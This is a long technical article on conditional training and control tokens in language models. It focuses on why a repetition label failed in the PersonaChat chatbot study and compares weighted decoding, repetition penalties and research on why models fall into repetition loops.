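# Conditional training and control tokens for behaviours absent from the training data

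## How control tokens work, and why they need contrasting examples

Conditional training makes a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, adjustable after training. Developers label each training example with the value of some attribute, such as its length, tone or repetitiveness. The model trains on the examples and labels together, and users can then choose a label to get matching output. The attribute is called the control variable, and the symbol or learned vector that represents its value is called a control token.

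Whether a control token works depends on what the training data contains. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tried to use a control token to stop a chatbot from repeating itself, but this failed because the human conversations in its training data contained too few repetitive replies. The argument that this is a limit of the method, and not just of that dataset, is short and mostly arithmetic, but it needs some background on how language models produce text.

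### Predicting the next word

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses the prompt "Q: What is the capital of Australia?" as an example. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and Perth get some too. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

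Developers train such a model on a large body of human writing. At each position, the model predicts the next word from the actual preceding words, and the training program computes a loss, −log P(next word | preceding words). The loss is zero if the model gave the next word a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and about ten bits if it gave 1/1,000. The program then uses the gradient to find which direction to move each adjustable number in the model to lower the loss, and moves each one a little that way.

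The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Nothing in it favours good text over bad.

### Turning probabilities into text

A decoding method then chooses the words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word, appends it and repeats. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) explains that this may not find the most probable sentence, because that sentence may contain a word that was only the second most probable at its step. Beam search reduces the problem by extending several partial sentences at once and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

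Sampling instead draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. Developers often adjust the probabilities or limit which words can be drawn. Lowering the "temperature" sharpens the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature nears zero. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable words, and nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95.

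The choice of decoding method strongly affects repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages under each method. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of texts, beam search in 28.94%, and plain sampling in 0.22%, close to the 0.28% in human writing. The model was the same throughout, so decoding alone caused the differences between methods. However, plain sampling sometimes draws from the tens of thousands of improbable words and drifts into incoherence.

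### Adding a label

An ordinary model of this kind estimates P(y|x), the probability of an output y given an input x. With conditional training, the model estimates P(y|x,z), where z is the value of the control variable. See's blog post on the chatbot study illustrates this with the question "What's your favorite hobby?", where z is set to HIGH for a very specific answer or LOW for a very generic one.

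The chatbot study uses a typical method. A program measures the attribute in every reply in the training set and sorts continuous measurements into buckets. Each resulting label z has its own vector of ten numbers, which the model receives as extra input at every word of the reply. Training minimises the loss −log P(y|x,z), averaged over the words of the reply, by adjusting the label vectors along with the rest of the model. At generation time there is no reply to measure, so the user sets z by hand.

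Kikuchi and colleagues used a version of this in 2016 to control output length, and Fan and colleagues used one in 2018 for summarisation. CTRL, released by Salesforce in 2019, applied the idea to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters. Its labels, called "control codes", mostly named the source of the text. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when the code was for a horror forum, and a positive review when the code was for product reviews.

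Keskar and colleagues point out that every control code traces back to a particular subset of the training data. They count this as an advantage because it lets them ask which sources a given text resembles, but it is also a restriction. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which describes a rival method for steering an already trained model, compared the two methods on seven topics and found matching CTRL codes for only five, with none for Military or Space. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) makes the more general criticism that someone has to build a dataset containing the wanted features, and the resulting model can use only the codes in that dataset.

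### When every example has the same label

A missing control code is easy to notice. Repetition is a subtler case, because a program can compute a repetition label for any text, and that label may still have no effect.

Suppose the label has two values, LOW and HIGH repetition, and every reply in the training data is labelled LOW. The label then doesn't distinguish any reply from the others, so the probabilities that minimise the loss given x and LOW also minimise it given x alone. The best possible P(y|x,LOW) therefore equals P(y|x), and a user who asks for LOW gets the same behaviour as from a model trained without labels. If that model loops in 29 of 100 outputs under beam search, the labelled model does too.

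The problem is worse for HIGH because its vector is never used during training. The loss therefore does not depend on the vector, and its gradient is always zero. The vector keeps its small random starting values, so a user who selects HIGH feeds the model noise. Models such as CTRL differ slightly because they use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them. In these models, an unused token does receive a gradient from the prediction side, but this only makes the model less likely to produce the token and does not teach it what text should follow.

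*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the same point in general form. If H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the coming text Y once the context C is known, then a model without labels cannot get its average loss below H(Y|C). With a label F, the limit becomes H(Y|C,F). The difference between the two limits, I(Y;F|C), is the information about the text that the label adds to the context. This difference is a model's only incentive to use the label, and it is zero when the label is constant.

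The formula also implies that a label is useless if the context already reveals what it says. Castillo and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on labels for hundreds of semantic features. To reduce this risk, they spliced unrelated stretches of text together, so that the preceding words would predict less and the labels more. They also discarded features that were present in over half of the text segments, or in fewer than 0.001% of them.

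*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models use informative labels. The researchers generated artificial sentences from grammars with five levels, picking one of two sets of rules at random at each level, and the labels named the picks. All 32 combinations were equally likely, so the labels varied about as much as they could. Supplying them at generation time cut the prediction loss substantially. Without them, the model did no better on average than one trained without labels, and it did much worse on very short prompts, presumably because a model that can read an attribute off a label gets less practice at inferring it. Given five symbols and no labels, the model trained without labels completed 81% of sentences grammatically, while a model trained with all five labels completed none.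 The gap had closed by 25 symbols.

A label that never occurred in training can sometimes work if it is made of parts that did. Keskar and colleagues also trained CTRL on documents with web addresses placed in front of them. They could then invent new addresses, with a new date or topic, and get text to match, though they report this through selected examples, not success rates. Even so, the result limits the argument about untouched vectors to labels that are arbitrary symbols. A label written in ordinary words starts with some meaning from elsewhere in the data, though that meaning may not cover the failure in question.

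### The same limit through Bayes' rule

There is a second route to the conclusion, and it is more useful for cases in between. The joint probability of an output and its label factors in two ways, and setting them equal gives

P(y|x,z) = P(y|x) × P(z|x,y) / P(z|x).

Conditioning on z therefore multiplies the ordinary model's probability of each output y by P(z|x,y), the probability that a labeller would give y the label z, and divides by a denominator that is the same for every y.

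The annotation program labels text very well, but it is not part of the model. The model has only the implicit labeller it learned from labelled examples. If all of those examples were LOW, a labeller that assigns LOW to everything would fit the training data. It would assign LOW even to a reply that repeats one sentence ten times, so it could not mark that failure down.

The table compares training sets of 1,000 replies that differ in how many of the replies repeat. For each set, it shows how much an ideal model would raise the probability of a clean reply when a user asks for LOW, and the most that the label could reduce the loss per reply. This maximum is the entropy of the label, its average unpredictability in bits.

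| Repetitive replies in 1,000 | Share with label LOW | Factor on a clean reply | Most the label can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 5 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 0.045 bits |
| 500 | 50% | 2 | 1 bit |

With five repetitive replies, the ideal model is fine: it learns that LOW excludes repetition and removes it altogether. A real model has to learn this from five examples, with an incentive about one twenty-second as large as in the balanced set. Suppose it comes away with a labeller that still gives some new loop a 90% chance of being LOW. Asking for LOW then multiplies the probability of that loop by 0.9/0.995, a cut of under 10%. If 500 examples bring the labeller's figure down to 1%, the multiplier is 0.01/0.5, and the loop becomes fifty times less likely. (The 90% and the 1% are invented for illustration. How fast a labeller improves with examples is an empirical question.)

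The number of examples matters as well as their share of the data. Castillo and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.001%, which is far lower than five in 1,000. But their corpus had 54 billion tokens in segments of roughly 256, so a feature at the cut-off still had some 2,000 examples.

People say a model has "not learned" to avoid a failure both when the failure is absent from the training data and when it is rare, but the two cases need different fixes. If the failure is absent, no relabelling helps, and someone has to supply failure examples, meaning training examples that show the unwanted behaviour. If it is rare, the label works in principle but may be too weak in practice. Adding more failure examples, or giving more weight to the existing ones, could fix that.

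The failure may also be common but unlabelled. A model trained on 500 clean and 500 repetitive replies without labels learns to produce both, and must infer from the context which kind to write. Castillo and colleagues describe this with a corpus that is part Wikipedia and part Reddit, where a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can make the model write like Reddit. In such cases the data already contains contrasting examples, so they only need to be labelled with an annotation program.

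### Failures that the data never contained

A model can produce loops even when its training data contains none, which may seem odd if the model imitates that data.

One answer is exposure bias, as described by Ranzato and colleagues. During training the model predicts each word from a human-written prefix (the text so far), but during generation the prefix consists of the model's own earlier choices. One odd word makes the prefix slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable, and the errors build up. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition is especially prone to this, since each copy of a phrase raises the probability of another.

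Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that if a model's average error per word is ε on human prefixes, its total error over T generated words lies between Tε, when mistakes do not compound, and T²ε, when they compound as badly as possible. They measured the error of a small GPT-2 model, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the true source of the text. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. Compounding raised the error by 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with beam search and 39% with plain sampling. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, barely reflected this increase because it scores predictions on human prefixes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for models that learn from a stronger model's text.

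He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a smaller effect in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They compared a model's continuations of human prefixes with its continuations of its own prefixes. Standard measures of quality and diversity differed by less than 1%, and the gap showed little sign of growing with longer prefixes. The model even produced fairly good text after a prefix of shuffled words. But they used plain sampling, and loops occur mainly with greedy decoding and beam search.

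The results of Arora and colleagues are more relevant to those methods, but they do not settle the cause. Greedy decoding and beam search look for high-probability text, and Holtzman and colleagues show that the text a model rates most probable is often repetitive. Some of the looping may therefore come from the search rather than from unfamiliar prefixes. The distinction matters little for conditional training, because in both cases the failure appears when the model generates text, and the annotation program ran earlier, on human replies.

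So a label for severe looping needs examples that may not exist until someone runs the model. Training on a model's own output is already routine for other purposes. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies the target for each next word, given what the student has written so far. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to heavily compressed models, and *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used it. The method corrects the student directly, without a control token.

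## The PersonaChat chatbot: a repetition label that did not work

See and colleagues describe the failed repetition label in a single footnote of their paper on what makes people enjoy talking to a chatbot. They varied each of four attributes of the chatbot's replies and measured how people's opinions changed. The attributes were repetition, specificity (how rare the words are), response-relatedness (how closely a reply connects to what the other person just said) and question-asking.

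The study tested both conditional training and weighted decoding on each attribute. Weighted decoding changes word scores while the model generates text and does not alter its training. Both methods used the same chatbot and data, so the study shows fairly directly what each could do that the other couldn't.

### A chatbot that repeated itself

The data came from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Each worker received a persona, a few lines such as "I'm left handed", and chatted with another worker for six to eight turns to get to know them. The training set has 8,939 conversations.

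The chatbot was a two-layer LSTM, a kind of neural network that was common before transformers. Its input was its persona and the whole conversation so far, and an attention mechanism let it look back at particular words. See and colleagues trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and responses, and then on PersonaChat. It wrote replies by beam search, keeping 20 partial replies at a time. It was a decent system for 2018, with automatic scores that would have placed it fourth out of 26 in ConvAI2, a competition on the same task.

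The chatbot was also very repetitive. See's doctoral thesis, *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (2021), reproduces a conversation in which a person asks the bot three times what it does for a living. Each time it replies that it is a Buddhist and asks "What about you?" Later it asks which city the person is from, gets an answer, and asks again.

The researchers measured repetition by counting repeated bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. They distinguished repetition of the speaker's own earlier turns, repetition within one reply, and repetition of the partner's words.

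| Source of replies | Repeats own earlier turns | Repeats within the reply | Repeats the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.65% | 0.38% | 5.10% |
| Greedy decoding | 35.88% | 8.08% | 12.20% |
| Beam search | 46.85% | 0.32% | 12.90% |

Under beam search, the bot repeated its earlier turns about ten times as much as people did, but it repeated itself within a single reply slightly less than they did. Readers could therefore see its main failure only by comparing a reply with the conversation before it, which helps explain why the label failed.

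### The footnote

Conditional training required an automatic measure of how repetitive each human reply was. The researchers used ROUGE-L precision, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the new text. If the bot has said "I am a buddhist what about you" and now says "I do like music what about you", the shared sequence is "I what about you", four words out of seven, so the score is 0.57. An exact copy scores 1. Each reply's label z was its highest score against any of the same speaker's earlier turns, sorted into buckets.

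See and colleagues report that the repetition label did not work because "there are not enough repetitive examples in the training data". They suggest data augmentation (adding artificial or altered examples) as future work.

They give no figures for any of this, including how many buckets they used, how many replies fell into each, or how much the labelled model repeated itself when they asked for low repetition. See kept the footnote word for word in the thesis two years later. The public release of the code and data, ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue*, includes labels for questions, relatedness and specificity, as well as trained label models for questions and specificity. It has no labels or trained label model for repetition. The release does include the conversations, so anyone could recompute the repetition label and count the examples, but the failed model is not available to inspect.

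See words the reason differently in the blog post about the study, writing that the training data "does not contain the kind of severely repetitive output we wish to prevent". "Not enough" suggests that such repetition was rare in the data, while "does not contain" suggests that it was absent. If it was absent, collecting more human conversations might never have helped.

Both descriptions could be true, because they may refer to different degrees of repetition. The 4.65% shows that people do repeat themselves in PersonaChat, but much of that is probably harmless reuse of word pairs such as "do you" and "what is", which appear in many questions. Giving the same answer to the same question three times is more serious, and an average over bigrams doesn't measure how often people did that.

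Using ROUGE-L precision to measure repetition may have made things worse. If someone says "me too" twice in a conversation, the second gets a precision of 1, the same as a copied sentence of seven words. The most repetitive bucket may therefore have held many short, ordinary replies. If so, a model that learned the label perfectly would have associated it with stock phrases as well as loops. See and colleagues don't discuss this, and it is hard to know how much it mattered without the bucket contents.

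### Penalising repetition during decoding

With the label out of the running, the researchers controlled repetition by weighted decoding, a method from a 2017 poetry generator by Ghazvininejad and colleagues. At each step of beam search, the program gives every candidate next word w a score:

score(w) = score(y₁…yₜ₋₁) + log P(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

Here score(y₁…yₜ₋₁) is the running total for the partial reply, and log P is the model's own log-probability for the word. Each fᵢ is a feature of the word in its context, and the developer picks its weight λᵢ. A negative weight makes words with that feature less likely to be chosen.

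The study used five binary repetition features. Three are 1 if adding the candidate word w would complete a bigram that already occurs in the bot's earlier turns, the current reply, or the partner's turns, respectively. The other two are 1 if w is a content word that the bot has already used in an earlier turn or in the current reply, respectively.

Adding λ to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e^λ. With a weight of −3.5, a word that completes a repeated bigram is scored as if it had 3% of its real probability. Penalties add up, so a copied seven-word sentence, with six repeated bigrams, loses 21 points, which is equivalent to dividing its probability by about 1.3 billion. A new question that repeats only "do you" loses 3.5 points and can still be chosen. A weight of −∞ forbids every repeat, which makes the method n-gram blocking (an n-gram is a run of n words).

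Weighted decoding doesn't need repetitive training examples. The program looks for repetition in the bot's own words as they appear, so it doesn't matter that people rarely talk that way. One difference See and colleagues list between the methods is that conditional training needs examples of the attribute, while weighted decoding can control anything that a program can compute word by word.

The researchers had more than 100 crowdworkers rate each of 28 versions of the bot after a six-turn chat, and adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters. The table shows the effect of penalising bigrams from the bot's earlier turns.

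| Weight | Factor on a repeating word's probability | Repeated bigrams | Avoiding repetition (1 to 3) | Engagingness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain beam search) | 1 | 46.85% | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 19.70% | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| −1.25 | 0.29 | 4.62% | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.75% | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| −∞ | 0 | 0% | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Humans | | 4.65% | 2.79 | 3.04 |

A weight of −1.25 reduced repetition to the human level, and −3.5 reduced it well below that. The researchers conclude that −3.5 was best. They may be right, but each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the evidence for −3.5 over −1.25 is weak, although the gain over plain beam search is clear.

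For their other experiments, See and colleagues combined the −3.5 penalty with a ban on repeated content words. This version beat plain beam search on all eight crowdworker questions, including ones with no obvious link to repetition, such as how well the bot listened (3.10 against 2.47). It came close to human scores on every question except whether it seemed human, where it scored 2.40 and people scored 3.35. They call repetition by far the biggest limit on the quality of simple chatbots of this type.

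### Where labels worked, and where weights broke down

Conditional training worked very well for question-asking. The annotation program only had to check for a question mark, which appeared in 28.8% of human replies. The researchers wanted to set the rate of questions over a whole conversation and let the model decide when to ask them, so they used eleven labels, from 0 to 10. They assigned replies to the labels at random, but made each label the same size and controlled its share of questions, with a tenth of the replies under label 1 containing a question, two tenths under label 2, and so on. When they moved the label from 0 to 10, the share of the model's replies containing a question rose from 1.40% to 97.72%.

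This design gave the model a lot of contrast. The groups were equal in size and ranged from 0% to 100% questions, so half the examples overall were questions. That is well above the natural rate, so the researchers must have dropped or repeated some examples to fill the groups. They could not have built comparable groups for severe repetition if the conversations contained none.

Weighted decoding controlled question-asking crudely because it works on single words. The researchers rewarded or penalised a list of question words. A penalty also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a large reward produced replies like "Who? When? How?"

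The two methods also interfered with each other. With the repetition penalty switched on, label 10 produced questions in only 79.67% of replies, mainly because it penalised the bigrams "do you" and "what is". The researchers fixed this by applying the bigram penalty only after the search, to choose among the finished candidates. The share of replies containing questions rose to 99.54%, but the rate of repeated bigrams also rose, to 7.64%.

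Specificity is the only attribute that both methods could control, so we can use it to compare how they behave at extreme settings. See and colleagues scored each word's rarity from 0 for the most common to 1 for the rarest. For conditional training, they averaged the scores in each reply and sorted the replies into ten equal-sized buckets, so every label again had plenty of examples. For weighted decoding, they used the rarity score as a feature.

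Human replies averaged 0.212 on this scale. The label raised the bot's average from 0.148 at the lowest setting to 0.246 at the highest, and the replies stayed sensible. Weighted decoding reached 0.404 at a weight of 8, but crowdworkers gave that version 2.87 out of 4 for making sense, compared with 3.58 for the version without specificity control. In one example, a weight of 10 turned a reply to a law student into a string of rare words from several languages, and a weight of −5 reduced it to "Oh" and a long row of dots.

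Moderate weights worked fine, though. In a separate comparison of how interesting the conversations were, the bot with a weight of 4 beat the repetition-controlled bot 75.5% of the time, while the best labelled version won only 56.2% of the time. A label steers the bot toward something the training data already contains, which kept the specificity replies sensible but also limited how specific they became.

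### Two explanations for one failure

The result for response-relatedness makes the footnote's explanation harder to accept. The researchers labelled each reply with its similarity to the partner's last message. To measure this, they represented each message as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the meanings of its words, and calculated how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. The model learned only a very weak connection between the label and the relatedness of its replies.

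They think the repetition label failed because the model could learn simple attributes of the output, such as the presence of a question mark, but not relationships between the input and the output. They don't attribute the failure to a shortage of examples.

But repetition across turns is also a relationship between the input and the output, because the label compares the new reply with the bot's earlier turns, which are part of the input x. The researchers' account therefore implies that the model would have struggled with this label even if the data had contained many repetitive replies.

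| Attribute | Readable from the reply alone? | Shortage of examples? | Did the label work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-asking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specificity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response-relatedness | No | None reported | No |
| Repetition across turns | No | Yes, according to the researchers | No |

The four results fit either explanation. The table includes no attribute that is readable from the reply alone but has few examples, so it can't isolate the effect of a shortage. The researchers could have created such a case by removing most of the questions from the training data and checking whether the question label still worked. Relatedness failed without any reported shortage, so the difficulty of relating output to input would be enough to explain the repetition result too.

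The comparison is imperfect because word overlap is more concrete than similarity of meaning, and the attention mechanism gave the bot direct access to the words it had used before. A network that can't learn to make its replies more or less relevant might still learn to copy or avoid copying.

The bot may instead have repeated itself without copying from its earlier turns. Beam search favours the most probable reply, and in small talk the same bland question can be the most probable reply at many points. To stop repeating itself, however, the bot would have to compare each new reply with its earlier turns. This explanation fits the measurements, which showed heavy repetition across turns and almost none within a reply, but the researchers did not test it. It also fits See's earlier work on summarisation, which reduced repetition by adding a mechanism, absent from the chatbot, to track what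 the summary had already covered.

The proposed data augmentation would have helped to separate the explanations. One could replace a human reply in a conversation with a copy of something the same speaker said earlier, and label it as highly repetitive. If the label then worked, a shortage of examples would have been at least part of the problem. If it still failed with thousands of such replies, the better explanation would be that the relation is hard to learn. See and colleagues did not run this experiment, but other researchers have since trained models on repetition they supplied themselves.

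The PersonaChat result can't show that the repetition label failed because it lacked contrasting examples. People who cite it as a demonstration of this are relying on the researchers' diagnosis. The general argument that a label needs contrasting examples does not depend on this chatbot.

The use of beam search also makes the results harder to interpret. In the blog post, See cites later findings by Holtzman and colleagues on decoding and repetition, and concedes that beam search was perhaps not the best choice for a chatbot. The team never tried sampling, so they don't know how well either control method would have worked with it, or how much repetition would have been left to control.

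Sampling would probably have left some repetition in the PersonaChat chatbot. Two larger chatbots from 2020 used different methods to choose replies. Meena sampled several and kept the one to which its model gave the highest probability, while BlenderBot used beam search with repetition blocking. See's thesis reports that the developers of both still had trouble with bots repeating their earlier turns and parroting the user. Sampling therefore did not fully fix the problem in Meena, though choosing the most probable candidate may have brought some of it back.

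### Weighted decoding since 2019

See's thesis judges conditional training to be the more stable and principled of the two methods, and notes that it had become the more widely used. For repetition in particular, however, developers still rely heavily on changing word scores during generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula behind two common settings, the frequency penalty α and the presence penalty β:

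new score of a token = old score − α × (number of times it has appeared) − β (if it has appeared at all)

This is weighted decoding with two very simple features. It ignores word order, so it penalises a comma or a person's name just as it does the start of a loop.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) generated 16,566 texts with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often a new token extended a run of at least four tokens that had already occurred. This happened at 12.4% of steps with no control, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty and 4.3% with n-gram blocking.

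Blocking lowered the scores of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, from 92.1% to 81.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79.2% to 71.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Worked solutions have to repeat phrases and quantities, which blocking prevents. See and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when their penalty suppressed the phrase "do you".

DRY, the method that Weidmann and colleagues propose, penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. At their settings, a match of two tokens cuts the odds of the next repeated token by about half, and a match of six cuts them by a factor of about 1,800. DRY reduced the rate of repeated runs to 6.5% and left the scores on both tests within 0.1 points of the original. Several popular open-source programs for running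 language models already include DRY, but one of the researchers invented it, so a comparison by outsiders would be useful. DRY penalises only exact repetition, so it would miss a bot that asked the same question in new words each time.

*CoLMbo-SV* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a model that writes reports comparing voice recordings. Combining a repetition penalty with blocking reduced the rate of repeated three-word sequences from 0.277 to 0.036, but a measure of how well the reports stuck to the evidence also fell, from 0.740 to 0.678, because a good report names the same features of a voice several times.

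Features defined on single tokens can also fail completely. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write bytes, which have only 256 possible values. Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on the model's loops, because every common byte appears within a few steps and the penalties lower the scores of all of them together. A ban on repeated byte sequences would have been triggered wrongly at 41% of steps in normal text. The developers used loop detection only to stop generation, and trained the model on its own output to reduce looping.

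For attributes that are harder to define than repetition, such as emotion, researchers now use a trained classifier instead of a hand-written feature. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) describes the usual method, which multiplies each word's probability by p^λ, where p is the classifier's probability that the reply has the wanted attribute. Taking logarithms gives the 2019 formula, with log p as the feature and λ as its weight.

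With a fixed λ, control still conflicts with fluency. Shin and colleagues therefore adjust the strength at every word, giving more weight to the language model or the classifier, whichever makes the more certain prediction. With one existing method on a small model, this raised the share of replies with the requested emotion from 76.98% to 81.03% without hurting grammar. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a different base method, the gain was only 0.23 points.

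However, this version of weighted decoding uses a classifier, which has to learn from labelled examples. A repetition classifier trained only on PersonaChat would have had the same few repetitive replies to learn from as the model trained with the control token. Weighted decoding was useful for repetition because See and colleagues could define repetition in a few lines of code, so they needed no labelled examples.

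## Is the failure really absent from the data? Loops and empty outputs

See's two descriptions of the PersonaChat data leave it unclear whether severe repetition was rare or absent. Researchers have since examined similar failures in larger datasets, and whether the data contains the failure depends on which failure it is. Long repetition loops hardly ever occur in human text, but models can learn to loop from ordinary repetition, which is very common. Training data often does contain empty and junk outputs, though few enough to overlook, and these can be the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model.

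### Why loops continue once they start

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that only 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on these articles, and it still looped under greedy decoding. Given the start of an article about a lunar crater, it wrote one new sentence and then stated the crater's location again and again.

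To find out why, they measured how the probability of a sentence changes as it recurs. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the whole text to the model, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each token of each copy. For "I love oranges", this means comparing the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For copy n of a sentence with L tokens, the average is

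TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ P(token l of copy n | all the text before it)

They also recorded the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the original sentence, and the share that had become both more probable and the model's top choice. They ran the test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

For all three kinds of text, over 90% of tokens were already more probable in the first repeat than in the original. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It happened even with random strings, so the model must have been copying the preceding text whether or not it made sense. The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

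A small increase in each token's probability makes repeating a whole sentence much more likely, because the probabilities multiply. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 90%, plain sampling repeats the whole sentence 35% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 90% of the time.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven newer models and 200 repetitions. Plain sampling always leaves some chance of escaping a loop. Nucleus sampling makes loops less likely to start, but it can also make them impossible to leave, because it discards improbable words. With a threshold of 0.9, the loop's next word becomes the only candidate once its probability reaches 0.9. In their tests, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages had become inescapable in this way by the last ten repetitions.

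Chen and Wang also independently tested DRY, the penalty that grows with the length of the repeated sequence. To protect formatting, DRY does not count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so it barely penalises loops made of short lines or records. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in their tests were of this kind. They also found that DRY's length-based penalty lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points on two sets of mathematics problems, whereas Weidmann and colleagues had found almost no decline with a much larger model.

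Failures other than exact repetition may reinforce themselves too. For an art installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026), a three-billion-parameter model endlessly continued a Joseph Conrad novella from its own output, while a second model judged the passages. The share of clean continuations was 82% after ten clean passages but only 28% after ten degenerate ones. However, "degenerate" covered incoherence, drifting away from the story and talking like a chatbot assistant, as well as repetition. A story that has drifted to new characters will tend to stay with them, and each further passage may count as another failure. The drop is therefore partly ordinary continuity, and it doesn't measure loops specifically.

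### Does repetition in the data cause loops?

Some researchers blame the training data for loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) summarises the two main studies. Fu and colleagues (2021) traced loops to "high-inflow" words, which many other words lead to. Li and colleagues (2023) sorted text by how repetitive it was, trained GPT-2 models on the sorted portions, and found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. To show that the link was causal, they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training.

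This is compatible with the 0.02% figure because Xu and colleagues counted whole sentences repeated in a row, while Li and colleagues studied repetition of words and phrases. Articles constantly repeat names, places and set phrases, so a good model has to learn to copy them. A model could learn this copying from its data and then overuse it, without ever seeing a loop.

The best direct evidence comes from Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of three sets of 20,000 examples from WikiText-103 and counted how many of each model's greedy outputs ended in loops.

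| Training examples | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 60.42% |
| 30 random sentences | 96.04% |
| 30 random sentences, with at most one token (usually the full stop) shared among any five neighbours | 1.67% |

The second and third datasets are the most useful comparison. They differ mainly in whether words recur from one sentence to the next, and that difference raised the loop rate from under 2% to 96%. Neither dataset has any continuity between sentences, and random selection would almost never put the same sentence twice in a row, so loops in the data were not necessary for the model to produce them.

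It is less clear why random sentences were worse than ordinary passages. Guan and Huang think the model had no chance to learn how long stretches of text move forward without repeating. But by their count, the random dataset also had about two and a half times as many recurring words, because unrelated sentences reuse common ones. Either could explain the gap. Training on the third dataset nearly eliminated loops but can't produce a useful model, because text that never reuses a word can't stay on a topic.

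Guan and Huang also found that models learn to copy before they learn most other things. Early in training, about 90% of a model's predictions were words that had already appeared in the preceding text, even when that text was human-written. Exposure bias can't explain this, because the model was not reading its own output. The excess repetition shrank with training but was still large when the loss on unseen text stopped improving, which is when developers would normally stop training.

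Data is not the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models with a test that starts from two random tokens, then repeatedly adds the most probable next token and keeps only the last two. Out of 96 starts per model, 45.8% ended in a single token repeating forever for Pythia-410M, but only 1% did for each of two models of similar size and different design trained on the same corpus. GPT-Neo-125M, which shares Pythia's general design and corpus, scored 5.2%, against 43.2% for the similar-sized Pythia-160M.

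So corpus and model size together do not determine the result. The models also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order, so what does determine it is unknown. The census can't refute Li and colleagues' finding, since they changed the training data and observed the effect, while Vera Zúñiga only compared finished models. The test is also far from normal use, because the models received two tokens at a time, and in a companion study nine tokens of preceding text were enough to change the results. A model that passes this test may still loop when it writes ordinary text.

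The census does count against the explanation based on high-inflow words. The tokens the models ended up on were high-inflow in 12 of the 13 models, but they were also very common. They had higher inflow than tokens of similar frequency in only one model.

Loops may not all work the same way inside a model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model the openings of 16,000 sentences, and its greedy continuations became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then showed the model each repeated passage twice, without the original opening, which made it repeat the passage again. The outputs were the same, but the model's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops, while in the induced loops it began low and climbed.

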